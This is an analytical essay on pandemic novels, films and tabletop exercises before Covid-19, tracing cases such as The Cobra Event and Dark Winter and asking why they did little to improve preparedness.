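# Pandemic thrillers and simulations before Covid-19, and why preparedness did not follow

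## What pandemic exercises and preparedness are, and how to judge whether a warning had an effect

Pandemic exercises are rehearsals in which officials, doctors and executives respond to an invented outbreak. Governments and research institutes ran many of them in the two decades before Covid-19, while novelists and film-makers told similar stories to a larger public. On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, held *Event 201* in New York, an exercise about a pandemic caused by a fictional coronavirus. Within weeks a real one was spreading in China, and people asked whether the organisers had foreseen it. The Center's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) replied that they had modelled a coronavirus pandemic but had explicitly said it was not a prediction. The many rehearsals seem to have helped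 little. The Global Health Security Index, a ranking of national readiness, put the United States and Britain in the top two places in 2019. Both then recorded some of the worst excess mortality of the pandemic, as Bourrier and Deml (2022) point out in *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*.

### Kinds of exercise

Emergency planners sort exercises by whether the players talk or act. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) separates "discussion-based" from "operations-based" exercises in its doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the same distinction in its *Simulation Exercise Manual* (2017).

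A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which a facilitator describes an emergency at some simulated moment and players talk through what they would do in their official roles. Scripted news, which planners call injects, then makes the emergency worse, and the clock can jump forward by days or weeks. The mood should be informal and free of stress, and FEMA wants players to be told that nobody will blame them for their decisions. A tabletop is cheap and easy for ministers to schedule, but it doesn't test whether a laboratory can process the samples.

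In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real procedures under time pressure. Controllers feed them events from a master list, other people play the outside world, and evaluators compare the staff's actions with the plan. Staff usually only simulate moving people and supplies, whereas in a full-scale exercise they actually move them. A drill repeats one procedure until people can do it well. WHO recommends starting with simple exercises and working up to complex ones.

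Almost anyone who can bring the right people together can run a tabletop exercise. The health ministers of the G20 countries took part in one in Berlin in May 2017, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise Manual* adapted it for others to run. *PIPDeploy* (Ghiga, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) describes a WHO version with a game board, in which national vaccine managers spend a day on five missions in an invented country called Timoa. In *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, an article on the medical news site Contagion, Eric Toner, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins centre, called its exercises "primarily educational tools". An exercise's results should be judged against its purpose. An exercise meant to educate leaders has failed if they do nothing afterwards. One meant to test an agency has succeeded once it exposes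 the faults, and whoever should have repaired them is responsible for any failure after that.

### After-action reports

The repairs should start from the after-action report. In FEMA's scheme evaluators trace each shortfall to its cause and draft a document that sets out what went well, what went badly and what should change. Every corrective action needs an owner and a deadline, and the agencies involved should track it until someone has completed it. WHO asks for much the same, often with costs attached. (It keeps the confusingly similar term "after action review" for inquiries into real emergencies.)

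A weak point is that the agencies that took part in the exercise also carry out the corrections and report progress to their own leaders. The exercise report comes with no money. FEMA's example of a good corrective action is a seminar, with dates, to clarify who does what when hazardous materials spill. An agency could hold that seminar on time and mark the correction complete without gaining any equipment.

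Donahue and Tuohy, in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, studied how emergency responders try to learn from incidents. They found that identifying lessons is fairly easy but learning them is much harder, and that the lessons tend to be "isolated and perishable". Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues more harshly that many lessons-learned reports are fantasy documents, which officials produce to prove that they have done something. Birkland was writing about real disasters, and the criticism may not apply to every exercise, but it is reason enough not to count a report as evidence that an exercise had an effect.

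Exercises often have no available report. Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, looked at 117 WHO-supported exercises from 2016 to 2019 but had reports for only 56. Some of the other reports may be in ministry files. Of those 56 exercises, 36 involved a tabletop exercise, 10 a functional exercise and 10 a full-scale one.

### The parts of preparedness

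WHO and the UN define preparedness as the ability of governments, response organisations, communities and individuals to anticipate, detect, respond to and recover from health emergencies. That is too broad to check a budget against. It helps to split it into six parts:

- Surveillance: the clinics, laboratories and reporting rules through which a health ministry learns that an unusual disease is about.
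- Testing and tracing: tests that show who has the disease, and staff who find each patient's contacts. The aim is to push down the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people infected by one case.
- Surge capacity: the ability of hospitals, laboratories and care services to expand quickly when demand jumps.
- Protective equipment: masks, gowns and gloves, in store or on firm order. In the United States the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve, holds these alongside drugs and vaccines.
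- Medical countermeasures: vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, with the means to make and deliver them.
- Legal authority: the power to quarantine people, close premises or license a new vaccine, and a clear answer to the question of who is in charge.

A country can be well prepared in some areas but not in others. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO and its partners delivered over 78 million donated doses of vaccine to 77 countries. Ghiga and colleagues report that deployment suffered badly because many countries had no plan for receiving and distributing the doses. Nine years later, only 60 of 104 countries in a global survey had such a plan. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a virus that has not yet appeared, so vaccine preparedness consists largely of research, factory capacity, contracts and import rules.

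The parts also differ in when they need money. A government can fill a warehouse in one good budget year, but it has to pay surveillance staff and contact tracers every year, including years without a pandemic.

Exercises cover the six parts unevenly. Of the 56 reports that Copper and colleagues read, 48 covered communication with the public, which is easier to rehearse than laboratory testing, while 29 covered health services and 24 covered laboratories. Yet when Think Global Health, a health policy website, listed what went wrong in the American response to Covid-19, the list prominently featured problems with physical resources, including diagnostics, masks, equipment and hospital space, along with confusion over who was responsible for what. People working on preparedness had identified all of these problems over the previous two decades.

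### What it would have cost

The National Academy of Medicine's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), produced by an international commission after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, provides a usable benchmark for what preparedness costs. It proposed about $4.5 billion a year of extra spending worldwide to repair local health systems, improve international coordination and speed up research. It put the expected loss from pandemics at more than $60 billion a year.

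Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, put the loss far higher, at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income, from influenza alone. They borrowed their method from insurers. Let s stand for the severity of a pandemic, in excess deaths per 10,000 people, and let r(s) be the chance that a pandemic worse than s strikes in any given year. The expected severity is then the area under the curve:

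E[s] = ∫ r(s) ds

The average annual death toll from pandemics is high, even though most years add nothing to it, because severe pandemics kill so many people. In one insurance model, a pandemic on the scale of 1918 has a 0.5% to 1% chance of occurring in any year, or about once every 100 to 200 years. Fan and colleagues estimate that severe pandemics account for 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people per year and moderate ones for 0.05. In a world population of roughly 7.35 billion, these rates add up to their figure of 720,000 deaths a year.

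They then put a monetary value on those deaths, using research on how much extra pay or compensation people want for a slightly higher risk of dying. This step accounts for most of the gap between their estimate and the roughly $80 billion a year found by earlier studies that counted only lost income.

Dividing $500 billion by $4.5 billion gives a ratio of about 111 to 1. With lost income alone it is about 18 to 1, and with the commission's own estimate about 13 to 1. These ratios would be rates of return only if $4.5 billion a year could prevent all pandemic losses, which nobody has claimed. A more useful measure is the share of the loss that the spending would have to prevent to pay for itself, which is 0.9% on the largest estimate and at most 7.5% on the smallest.

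Both figures in the division need qualifying. Fan and colleagues call their risk estimates relatively crude, because pandemics are rare, and acknowledge that putting a monetary value on small risks of death is controversial. Their loss estimate covers only influenza, whereas the commission's money would have gone to infectious disease in general. The $4.5 billion was also a global sum on top of existing budgets, so it doesn't show what it would have cost to prepare the United States or Britain well. High-income countries account for only 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths, though their expected loss is still about 0.3% of national income.

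The two main figures are also easy to misstate. Ghiga and colleagues wrongly give $4.5 billion as what the world was already spending and $500 billion as the cost of a single pandemic.

Still, on any of the three estimates, preparedness cost little compared with the losses it was meant to protect against. The economist Lawrence Summers, one of Fan's co-authors, spoke at the launch of the commission's report. In *Global security and pandemic risk*, he judged that no other global problem had so high a "ratio of seriousness to policy preparation".

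### Focusing events, real and staged

Governments often pass over cheap precautions. Political scientists' standard explanation for why this sometimes changes is a focusing event, a sudden, harmful and visible event that puts a problem on the public and political agenda. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also spur interest groups to organise. The extent of these effects depended on the event and on the community of experts and lobbies around it.

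Whether a drama can count as a focusing event depends partly on the definition. John Kingdon, the political scientist whose theory made the term popular, used it loosely. His examples included a powerful symbol that catches on and a policymaker's personal experience. By that standard, a film could count as a symbol and a day at a tabletop exercise as a personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's notion was too broad. Under the narrower definition, which requires actual harm, a staged pandemic does not qualify.

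The narrower definition reflects a real difference between disasters and exercises. A disaster leaves behind bereaved families, a failed agency and a bill, all of which sustain pressure to act after news coverage fades. An exercise causes no such losses, and its participants know that the organisers wrote the script, so anyone who dislikes the lesson can blame the assumptions. A closed exercise also reaches only a few dozen people, and although a film may reach millions, few of them set budgets.

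A drama can show a harm before it happens and give people who already want a policy a vivid way to argue for it. That may be enough to influence policy if a proposal is ready and the right official sees the drama. But this is a lot to expect when even real outbreaks don't hold attention for long. The National Academy of Medicine's commissioners observed that each outbreak brings a burst of activity and reports, after which political interest fades.

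### Five tests

Finding a policy that came after a drama is therefore only the start. Before a film or an exercise gets the credit, it should pass five tests:

1. The dramatization came first. If the bill or the purchase was already under way, the drama did not start it.
2. Officials say that it moved them, ideally at the time and in a setting where they had no reason to flatter the organisers.
3. The policy matches what the drama depicted. A story about a smallpox attack might explain a purchase of smallpox vaccine. It would be a poor explanation for a new influenza laboratory.
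4. No real event explains the policy better.
5. The effect lasted. The natural cut-off is the start of 2020: was the law in force, the store full and the team still employed when Covid-19 arrived?

The hardest test is whether real events could explain the policy instead. American policymakers faced the anthrax attacks of 2001, SARS in 2003, the bird flu scare of 2005, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. Congress passed pandemic legislation in 2006 and renewed it in 2013, and the government issued national health security strategies in 2009 and 2015. Almost any exercise of the period therefore took place close to a real emergency and was followed by a new policy, so timing alone is weak evidence that the exercise had an effect. If the timing, testimony and content all fit but a real outbreak was also pressing, it is fair to conclude only that the drama may have shaped the policy or sped it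 up.

Officials' testimony can overstate or understate a warning's influence. An official may mention a film only because it makes a good anecdote, or may change a plan because of an exercise and never say so. Some effects also don't appear in budgets or statutes. For example, people who met at an exercise may know whom to call in a crisis. A drama that fails these tests has not been shown to affect policy, though it may have done so.

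## Outbreak novels and films from the 1990s on, and what they did to audiences

Epidemic thrillers are older than the 1990s. In *Panic in the Streets* (1950), health officials and police in New Orleans agree to keep a death from pneumonic plague out of the press. Around 1990, scientists became alarmed. In 1989, when AIDS had already shown how far a new infection could travel, virologists held a conference in Washington on emerging viruses. In 1992 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, warned in a report that more such infections would come. The geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg co-chaired the committee that wrote it. Within three years, bestselling books and Hollywood films had taken up the same worry.

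### From monkeys in Virginia to smallpox in New York

Richard Preston's *The Hot Zone* (1994) is nonfiction with the pace of a thriller. Much of it concerns a 1989 outbreak of an Ebola virus among monkeys in Reston, Virginia, near Washington, and readers could easily conclude that the suburbs had narrowly escaped a catastrophe. As MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) pointed out, some people had been in contact with the virus for up to six weeks before the authorities heard of it, longer than Ebola's incubation period of two to 21 days. Four animal handlers showed signs of infection, but none fell ill.

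Wolfgang Petersen based his film *Outbreak* (1995) on Preston's book, according to *Deontological or Utilitarian*, an essay on the film's ethics. The film opens in Africa in 1967, where American officers firebomb a village to wipe out a fictional virus called Motaba, after taking blood samples for a secret weapons programme. Decades later, an imported monkey brings the virus to a small town in California, where it kills residents. Army doctors find the monkey, make a serum from its blood and persuade a bomber crew not to destroy the town.

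Preston turned to fiction with *The Cobra Event* (1997), a crime novel in which a deranged scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. The virus is part smallpox, part common cold and part insect virus, and its victims chew off their own lips and fingers. C. J. Peters, an expert on dangerous viruses at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told MIT Technology Review that there was "no way in hell it would work".

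In February 2002, a few months after anthrax sent through the post had killed five Americans, the BBC broadcast *Smallpox 2002*, which used a real virus instead of an invented one. It is presented as a documentary looking back on a smallpox attack that starts in New York and kills millions around the world. In eight years, the threat in outbreak stories had moved from rainforest viruses to bioterrorism, and the style from adventure film to mock documentary.

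### The outbreak narrative

Many of these works share a plot that the literary scholar Priscilla Wald (2008), in *Contagious*, called the outbreak narrative. It begins when scientists identify a new infection. In the 1990s versions, this tends to happen somewhere the story treats as "primitive", usually in Africa, as a Bookforum (2008) review of Wald's book noted. The infection then travels along the networks that connect people, and a "patient zero" and perhaps a superspreader give it a human face. Finally, epidemiologists work out how it spreads and contain it. In a conversation published during Covid-19, Wald and Weed also traced this plot through scientific and journalistic accounts of disease.

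The plot of *Outbreak* covers a good deal of pandemic preparedness. A doctor notices something odd, which is a form of surveillance, the heroes race to find a medical countermeasure, and a general with a bomber represents legal authority. The film leaves out duller matters, such as a gown shortage caused by a committee's decision to cut the order two years earlier. Hospitals appear mainly as places where people die, and care homes, where a large share of Covid-19 deaths occurred in many rich countries, don't appear at all. The story also ends at containment, so it doesn't show a second winter, a new variant or an argument about reopening schools.

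A plot like this can frighten people for two hours and still reassure them. If a brilliant doctor can produce a cure at the end, it hardly matters whether anyone paid for a vaccine factory beforehand. Even *Contagion* (2011), a far more careful film, ends with a vaccine. *COVID-19, Contagion, and Vaccine Optimism*, which applies Wald's ideas to that film, describes doctors cast as heroes and a vaccine with "transcendent status". Governments struggled in 2009 to get doses made, shipped and accepted, but that work is hard to make exciting.

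Wald's book shows what the stories have in common, but other evidence is needed to show what audiences believed afterwards. Some later works also departed from the formula. In the South Korean monster film *The Host* (2006), officials hunt for a virus that turns out not to exist, and the central family learns to fear the government at least as much as the monster. Hsu, in *A Monster Movie Nailed South Korea's MERS Problem*, saw the same distrust when a real coronavirus, MERS, reached the country years later. Apart from its zombies, Mira Grant's novel *Feed* (2010) is closer to the experience of 2021 than *Outbreak* is. A third of Americans have succumbed to a virus, no cure arrives, and, as *Emerging Infectious Literatures and the Zombie Condition* recounts, the survivors live with no-go areas, decontamination routines and constant screening.

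### What audiences took away

In one experiment, people who watched *Outbreak* came away believing less that they controlled their own health and more that chance did. Their faith in doctors depended on how realistic they found the film. This fatalism doesn't fit well with the idea that rescue plots simply reassure audiences. It probably does little to encourage preparation either, since people who attribute their health to luck have less reason to do anything about it. But the experiment measured beliefs, and did not show what viewers went on to do.

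The CDC unintentionally ran something closer to a test of whether people would act. Ali Khan's *Preparedness 101* (2011), posted on the agency's blog on 16 May, explained how to get ready for a zombie apocalypse. It gave the ordinary advice to put together an emergency kit and agree on two family meeting places. The joke was that a household ready for zombies would also be ready for a hurricane or a pandemic. The blog had more than 2.3 million page views within a week, according to the National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change* (2015).

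Fraustino and Ma (2015), in *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign*, tested whether the CDC's zombie message worked. They randomly assigned 232 college students (Newswise, 2015) to versions of the message that differed in medium (social or traditional) and in tone. The serious version was the same text with natural disasters in place of zombies. Students who read about zombies reported significantly weaker intentions to get a kit, make a plan or look for more information. The medium made no difference. *The persuasive efficacy of real versus salient hazard scenarios* (2018) similarly reports that a message about a hurricane, tornado or earthquake did more for people's attitudes and intentions to prepare than the zombie message did.

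Fraustino and Ma's study can't show that the zombie post did harm, though the National Communication Association's article suggests that it may have lowered some readers' intentions to prepare. The study compared a funny message with a serious one and had no group that read nothing, so the zombie post might still have been better than no post. Reach also matters. Before the post, the CDC's blog averaged about 80 page views an hour, or roughly 13,000 a week. The zombie post brought in over 170 times as many. It could have been a hundred times less persuasive per view than a serious post and still have led more people to prepare, provided that it encouraged preparation at all. Nobody has shown that it did. The study measured only students' stated intentions, and people who say they will buy bottled water may not buy it.

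In April 2020, with a real pandemic under way, Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues surveyed Americans online for *Pandemic practice* (2020) and analysed 310 responses. They proposed that frightening fiction works as a rehearsal, letting people safely learn how others behave in a disaster and practise managing their own fear. They asked participants which kinds of film they liked, how they were coping and how well prepared they had been, and adjusted for age, sex, income, personality and general enjoyment of films.

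Horror fans reported less distress. Fans of what the researchers called "prepper" genres (zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films) reported both less distress and more preparedness. The link with preparedness was small. A one-unit rise in enthusiasm for these films went with a rise of 0.11 units in preparedness (standard error 0.04). Similarly, the 72 people who had never seen a pandemic film felt less prepared than the 73 who had seen several. Based on the published test statistics, past viewing of pandemic films accounts for about 4.5% of the variation in preparedness left after the adjustments.

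The films may not have caused even that. People who already store food may well enjoy films in which stored food helps the characters survive, and Scrivner and colleagues say their study is correlational. Participants also reported their own preparedness a month into the emergency, when their memory of how prepared they had been could have changed. Morbid curiosity, an interest in learning about dangerous things, was associated with better spirits (a coefficient of 0.20) but not with preparedness (0.02).

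All of this concerns private households, which can't buy a national vaccine reserve or staff a public laboratory. Fiction could affect such reserves and laboratories only through voters or the people who write budgets. None of these researchers measured support for public spending, but there is at least one famous case of fiction influencing the people who write budgets.

### *The Cobra Event* and Clinton's biodefence money

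The historian Susan Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, reconstructed Bill Clinton's reaction to the novel *The Cobra Event* from documents, memoirs and interviews with nine participants. In late December 1997 Clinton met the geneticist Craig Venter at a private gathering and asked whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another virus. Venter said it was possible and recommended the novel. Clinton read it, was frightened and began asking officials and members of Congress for their opinion. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, called the scenario "theoretically plausible".

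In March 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, held a secret tabletop exercise for about forty senior people, including Cabinet members. His boss, Sandy Berger, had advised him to terrify them so that they would want to spend money on the problem. The exercise featured a virus that looked like smallpox but killed through an incurable haemorrhagic fever. William Haseltine, a biotechnology executive, had devised it. Clarke demanded to know what each department would do, but the participants had little idea. Nobody discussed whether such a virus could exist or whether terrorists could get hold of it.

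On 10 April seven outside experts, including Lederberg and Venter, met Clinton and the Cabinet. Clinton asked whether the fears in Preston's novel were plausible, and the experts assured him they were. They later proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines. In June the administration asked Congress for about $300 million extra and got most of it. At the Department of Health and Human Services, money for countering bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in the 1998 fiscal year to $173.1 million in 1999. The 1999 total included $62 million for public health infrastructure, $35 million for research and $51 million for the stockpile, which grew into the Strategic National Stockpile.

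Several people close to the policy gave the novel some of the credit. Khan, who had once run the agency in charge of the stockpile and also wrote the zombie post, told Time during Covid-19 that the novel had helped guide Clinton's thinking. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, opened a 1999 article on biodefence with it. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, Clinton (1999) brought up the novel himself when asked how he had become interested in the subject, and remarked that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". At a U.S. Senate hearing on epidemics and bioterrorism in 1997 or 1998, a senator said that Preston's earlier book, *The Hot Zone*, had got him thinking about the problem.

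But Clinton mentioned the novel partway through a long answer. He had first cited the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Oklahoma City bombing, the attacks on American embassies in Africa and the size of the Soviet chemical and biological programmes. He also cited Tokyo, where the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the subway in March 1995 and killed 12 people. That attack had already prompted Congress, after hearings that dwelt on the cult, to authorise $42.6 million in 1996 to prepare for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. The novel came out a year later, so it can't have started the policy.

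There were other warnings about biological weapons the winter Clinton read it. In November 1997 William Cohen, the defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington. He was preparing the public for the vaccination of American troops against Iraqi anthrax. In February 1998 Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who had defected in 1992, went public, telling ABC that the Soviet arsenal could have killed the world's population several times over. Congress approved the new money after al-Qaeda bombed the embassies that August.

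The novel was also connected to the lobbying. Wright found that Richard Danzig, a Pentagon official who had long warned of bioterrorism, helped Preston gain access to people in government and made literary suggestions. Frank Young, who had run emergency preparedness at the health department, also advised Preston. Young was later one of the seven experts whom Clinton asked about the novel's plausibility, and he wrote up their proposals.

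The government's purchases also fit the other alarms at least as well as they fit the novel. Antibiotics can treat anthrax, the agent in Cohen's warning, but not a virus like the engineered one in the novel. *The Cobra Event* probably gave an already worried president a vivid picture of the danger, and it may have sped up decisions that Tokyo, Iraq and the Soviet revelations were already pushing him towards. Any influence it had lasted longer than that of most dramas, since the stockpile still existed when Covid-19 arrived.

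Critics thought the money misdirected. MIT Technology Review compared Peters's rough estimate of 6,000 deaths a year worldwide from Ebola, Lassa and similar viruses with the 3 million from tuberculosis in 1997. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, complained that counterterrorism spending wasn't based on a sound assessment of the threat. Clinton (1999), who was asking for nearly $1.4 billion for defence against chemical and biological terrorism, joked in *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* that thanks to Lederberg's experts nobody now thought he was "just reading too many novels late at night". He answered the criticism by saying that the same vaccines and diagnostic tests would help against emerging natural diseases, so the country would benefit even if no attack came.

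In the 1999 budget, Congress set aside $1 million for a centre at Johns Hopkins University under Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox. Two decades later the same centre, under a new name, held Event 201.

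## Dark Winter and the smallpox programme, 2001 to 2004

John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official under Clinton, later ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. There he proposed an exercise in which former senior officials would handle a biological attack on the United States. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, two doctors at Henderson's centre at Johns Hopkins, designed it with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research organisation, and they called it Dark Winter.

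The designers meant to alarm people. In *Unprepared*, a study of how disease became a matter of national security, Lakoff writes that many security officials still doubted that a mass biological attack was a credible threat, since none had ever happened. The threat also competed for their attention with nuclear proliferation, the Y2K computer bug and the rise of China.

### Three meetings

Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. The players acted as the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the heads of the CIA and the FBI, jobs they had once held, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The journalists who played the press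 included Judith Miller of the New York Times, who had interviewed Clinton about bioterrorism two years earlier.

*Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) is the script of the exercise. It contains the briefings, memos and news summaries that the players received, but not their replies.

The first meeting was set on 9 December 2002. The council had gathered to discuss Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border, but Nunn opened with the news that the CDC had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City. O'Toole, playing a deputy health secretary, reported 20 confirmed cases there and 30 suspected ones in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The players did not know that attackers had already infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities. Smallpox takes 9 to 17 days to produce symptoms, has no treatment and kills about 30% of its victims. Vaccination within a few days of exposure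 can prevent it, but the United States had stopped vaccinating routinely in 1972 and, according to Inglesby's briefing, 80% of the population was susceptible.

The government had 12 million doses. Keating wanted to promise vaccine within 72 hours to all 3.5 million Oklahomans, which would have used 29% of the supply. O'Toole offered three plans. The first would vaccinate only patients' contacts and key workers, with a reserve for the military, and leave 8.9 million doses. The second would also vaccinate all residents of the three cities, leaving 6.1 million. The third would also send a share to every state at once, leaving 1.4 million. The players chose to concentrate on contacts, health workers and public safety staff, an approach called ring vaccination. They also chose to keep some doses for the armed forces.

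By the second meeting, six days later in the story, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, 300 people had died and only 1.25 million doses remained. Under political pressure, officials had abandoned ring vaccination and sent a million doses to each of the three states hit first and half a million to each of 12 others. Together with 1.75 million for the military, those shipments account for the entire fall from 12 million. Crowds had rioted at a vaccination site in Philadelphia, and 20 of Oklahoma's 138 hospitals had closed.

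The fictional governor of Texas then closed the border with Oklahoma to anyone without proof of recent vaccination. The players argued over whether the president should take command of the National Guard, which normally answers to the governors. When a governor objected, the attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where Robert E. Lee's Confederate army surrendered in 1865. Nunn feared chaos if Washington and the states fought each other. Keating said the governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". According to a memo to the attorney general, the health secretary could probably impose quarantine across state lines, but had never issued the regulations for doing so.

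By the third meeting, set on 22 December, the country had 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine. Ten other countries also had cases. The vaccine had run out, and the next doses were at least four weeks away. At 100 contacts per patient, health workers would have had to find 1.6 million people. O'Toole showed a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February, with a note that the numbers were highly speculative. The exercise ended soon after newspapers received anonymous letters threatening more attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Gulf.

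Some of the players learned a good deal. Keating said afterwards that such a weapon "can cause havoc in my state that I know nothing about". But Lakoff points out that no decision available to the players could have averted disaster. The designers had ensured this when they set the size of the attack, the shortage of vaccine and how fast the disease spread.

### Ten infections per case

The rate of spread became the most disputed part of the exercise. The script does not state the assumed rate directly. O'Toole told the players that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, but the projection at the last meeting rises tenfold with each generation of cases. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002), the designers' own account, later confirmed the number. They assumed ten new infections per case, based on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, according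 to the summary in CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002).

The arithmetic is simple. If 3,000 people catch smallpox in the attack and each case infects R others, then:

cases in generation n = 3,000 × R^(n−1)

The script allows 17 days per generation. The table shows three generations of spread for R = 10 and R = 3. In the last column, R starts at 10 and drops to 2.5 after the first generation. This 75% cut matches the reduction in transmission from control measures in Europe over the same years, according to *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks*.

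| Generation ends | Ten each | Three each | Ten, then 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December (the attack) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 January | 30,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 January | 300,000 | 27,000 | 75,000 |
| 6 February | 3,000,000 | 81,000 | 187,500 |

In the last row, ten infections per case produce 37 times as many cases as three. At three per case, the attack and the whole next generation come to 12,000 cases by early January, fewer than the 16,000 the players had already seen on 22 December.

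*Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), by researchers at the CDC, used the lower figure of three people infected per case and described even that as notably higher than most historical averages. Its appendix reviewed past outbreaks and found that a case had typically infected fewer than two people. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) examined 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945 and found a median of two, counting only spread from the first cases, before controls had much effect. Before the exercise, the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) had explained that people with smallpox fall ill before they are fully infectious, so in countries where the disease was not established it had spread mainly to close family.

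Lakoff reports that Dark Winter's designers took their rate of ten new infections per case from Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak. They had looked at 34 European outbreaks and chose this one because its rate would produce a cascading crisis. The outbreak did spread quickly at first. A pilgrim returning to Kosovo infected 11 people, who infected 140 more, or about 13 each. One patient, who passed through three hospitals, infected 38. But the 140 infected only 23 others, or about 0.2 each, and the outbreak ended.

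Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, accepts that planners may reasonably prepare for the worst case, but complains that the players heard nothing about why the 1972 Yugoslav outbreak was so bad. Kosovo had 5% of Yugoslavia's population and 71% of the cases. Its mostly Albanian people had poor clinics and roads, and up to 30% of them were unvaccinated. Even there the virus spread erratically. None of the 37 people who shared a bus with the pilgrim who brought the virus to the country caught smallpox, nor did any of the 21 members of his household.

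The designers had several answers. Their figures, they wrote, "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". The 3 million cases were a worst case, in which no more vaccine arrived and broad containment failed, and the experts advising the council expected to contain the epidemic. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' page about the exercise, adds that smallpox had never broken out in a population so dense, mobile and unvaccinated. Larsen went further in an interview, Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*, calling the rate irrelevant to the question of whether the country was prepared. (He also remembered it as three, which can't be squared with the script.)

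The argument about immunity has some merit. Meltzer and colleagues conceded that each case in modern America might infect more than two people, though nobody could show this reliably. Bhatnagar and colleagues thought the difference in immunity between modern America and post-war Europe was smaller than it looks, because most Europeans had been vaccinated only as children and few adults had recent protection. They also found that the first cases infected a median of 12 people each where most of the spread happened in hospitals, compared with one where it happened in the wider community.

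Ten new infections per case is therefore a defensible figure for the first round of an outbreak that gets into hospitals before anyone recognises it. It is much harder to defend for three rounds, because by the later ones doctors know what they are looking for. Whatever the designers wrote in 2002, the officials at Andrews had been told that the historical figure was 13 to 20.

Even at a lower transmission rate, the players would have run short of vaccine. Meltzer and colleagues found that health authorities had used a median of 2,155 doses per case in a set of past outbreaks. If the players had used as many, 12 million doses would have covered about 5,600 cases, fewer than half of the 12,000 that three infections per case would have produced by early January.

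The size of the attack matters as much for the stockpile as the rate of spread. Meltzer and colleagues thought 40 million doses should be enough, but they assumed 100 initial infections, which led to about 4,200 cases over a year of quarantine and vaccination. In their model, total cases rise in proportion to initial infections. Starting with Dark Winter's 3,000 gives 126,000 cases and, at 2,155 doses per case, about 272 million doses, nearly one for every American at the time. That is probably too high, since many patients in a large epidemic would share contacts. Still, someone who accepted the CDC's rate of spread and Dark Winter's 3,000 initial infections could have argued for a very large purchase.

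Barrett reports that Dark Winter's designers assumed three grams of airborne virus would infect 3,000 people. There is little historical evidence to check that figure against. Barrett doubts that smallpox would make an effective weapon, partly because the virus degrades outside the body.

### The briefings and the vaccine order

Nunn told a House hearing on 23 July 2001 that Dark Winter had been only a test, but "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". At a congressional hearing where Hamre showed a video of the exercise, the chairman said he had felt as if he were in a movie. When he asked his staff how the government finally got the outbreak under control, they told him that the exercise had ended with the outbreak still uncontrolled.

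At first, relatively few people heard about the exercise, and most of those who did were not very alarmed, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. After 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. Larsen took a vial of powder as fine as that in a biological weapon to a White House meeting with Cheney, and no security officer asked about it, according to NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*, published that October. Tom Ridge, who ran the new Office of Homeland Security, and leaders of Congress were also briefed.

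Pitt Med reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of Cheney's briefing. This is the most direct link between the exercise and a purchase, but it comes from a magazine profile of O'Toole and her colleagues, published after they had moved to Pittsburgh. The profile also leaves out an earlier CDC contract for 40 million doses, which was listed on a slide at Dark Winter with the first deliveries due in 2004. Henderson and colleagues had already recommended a stockpile of that size.

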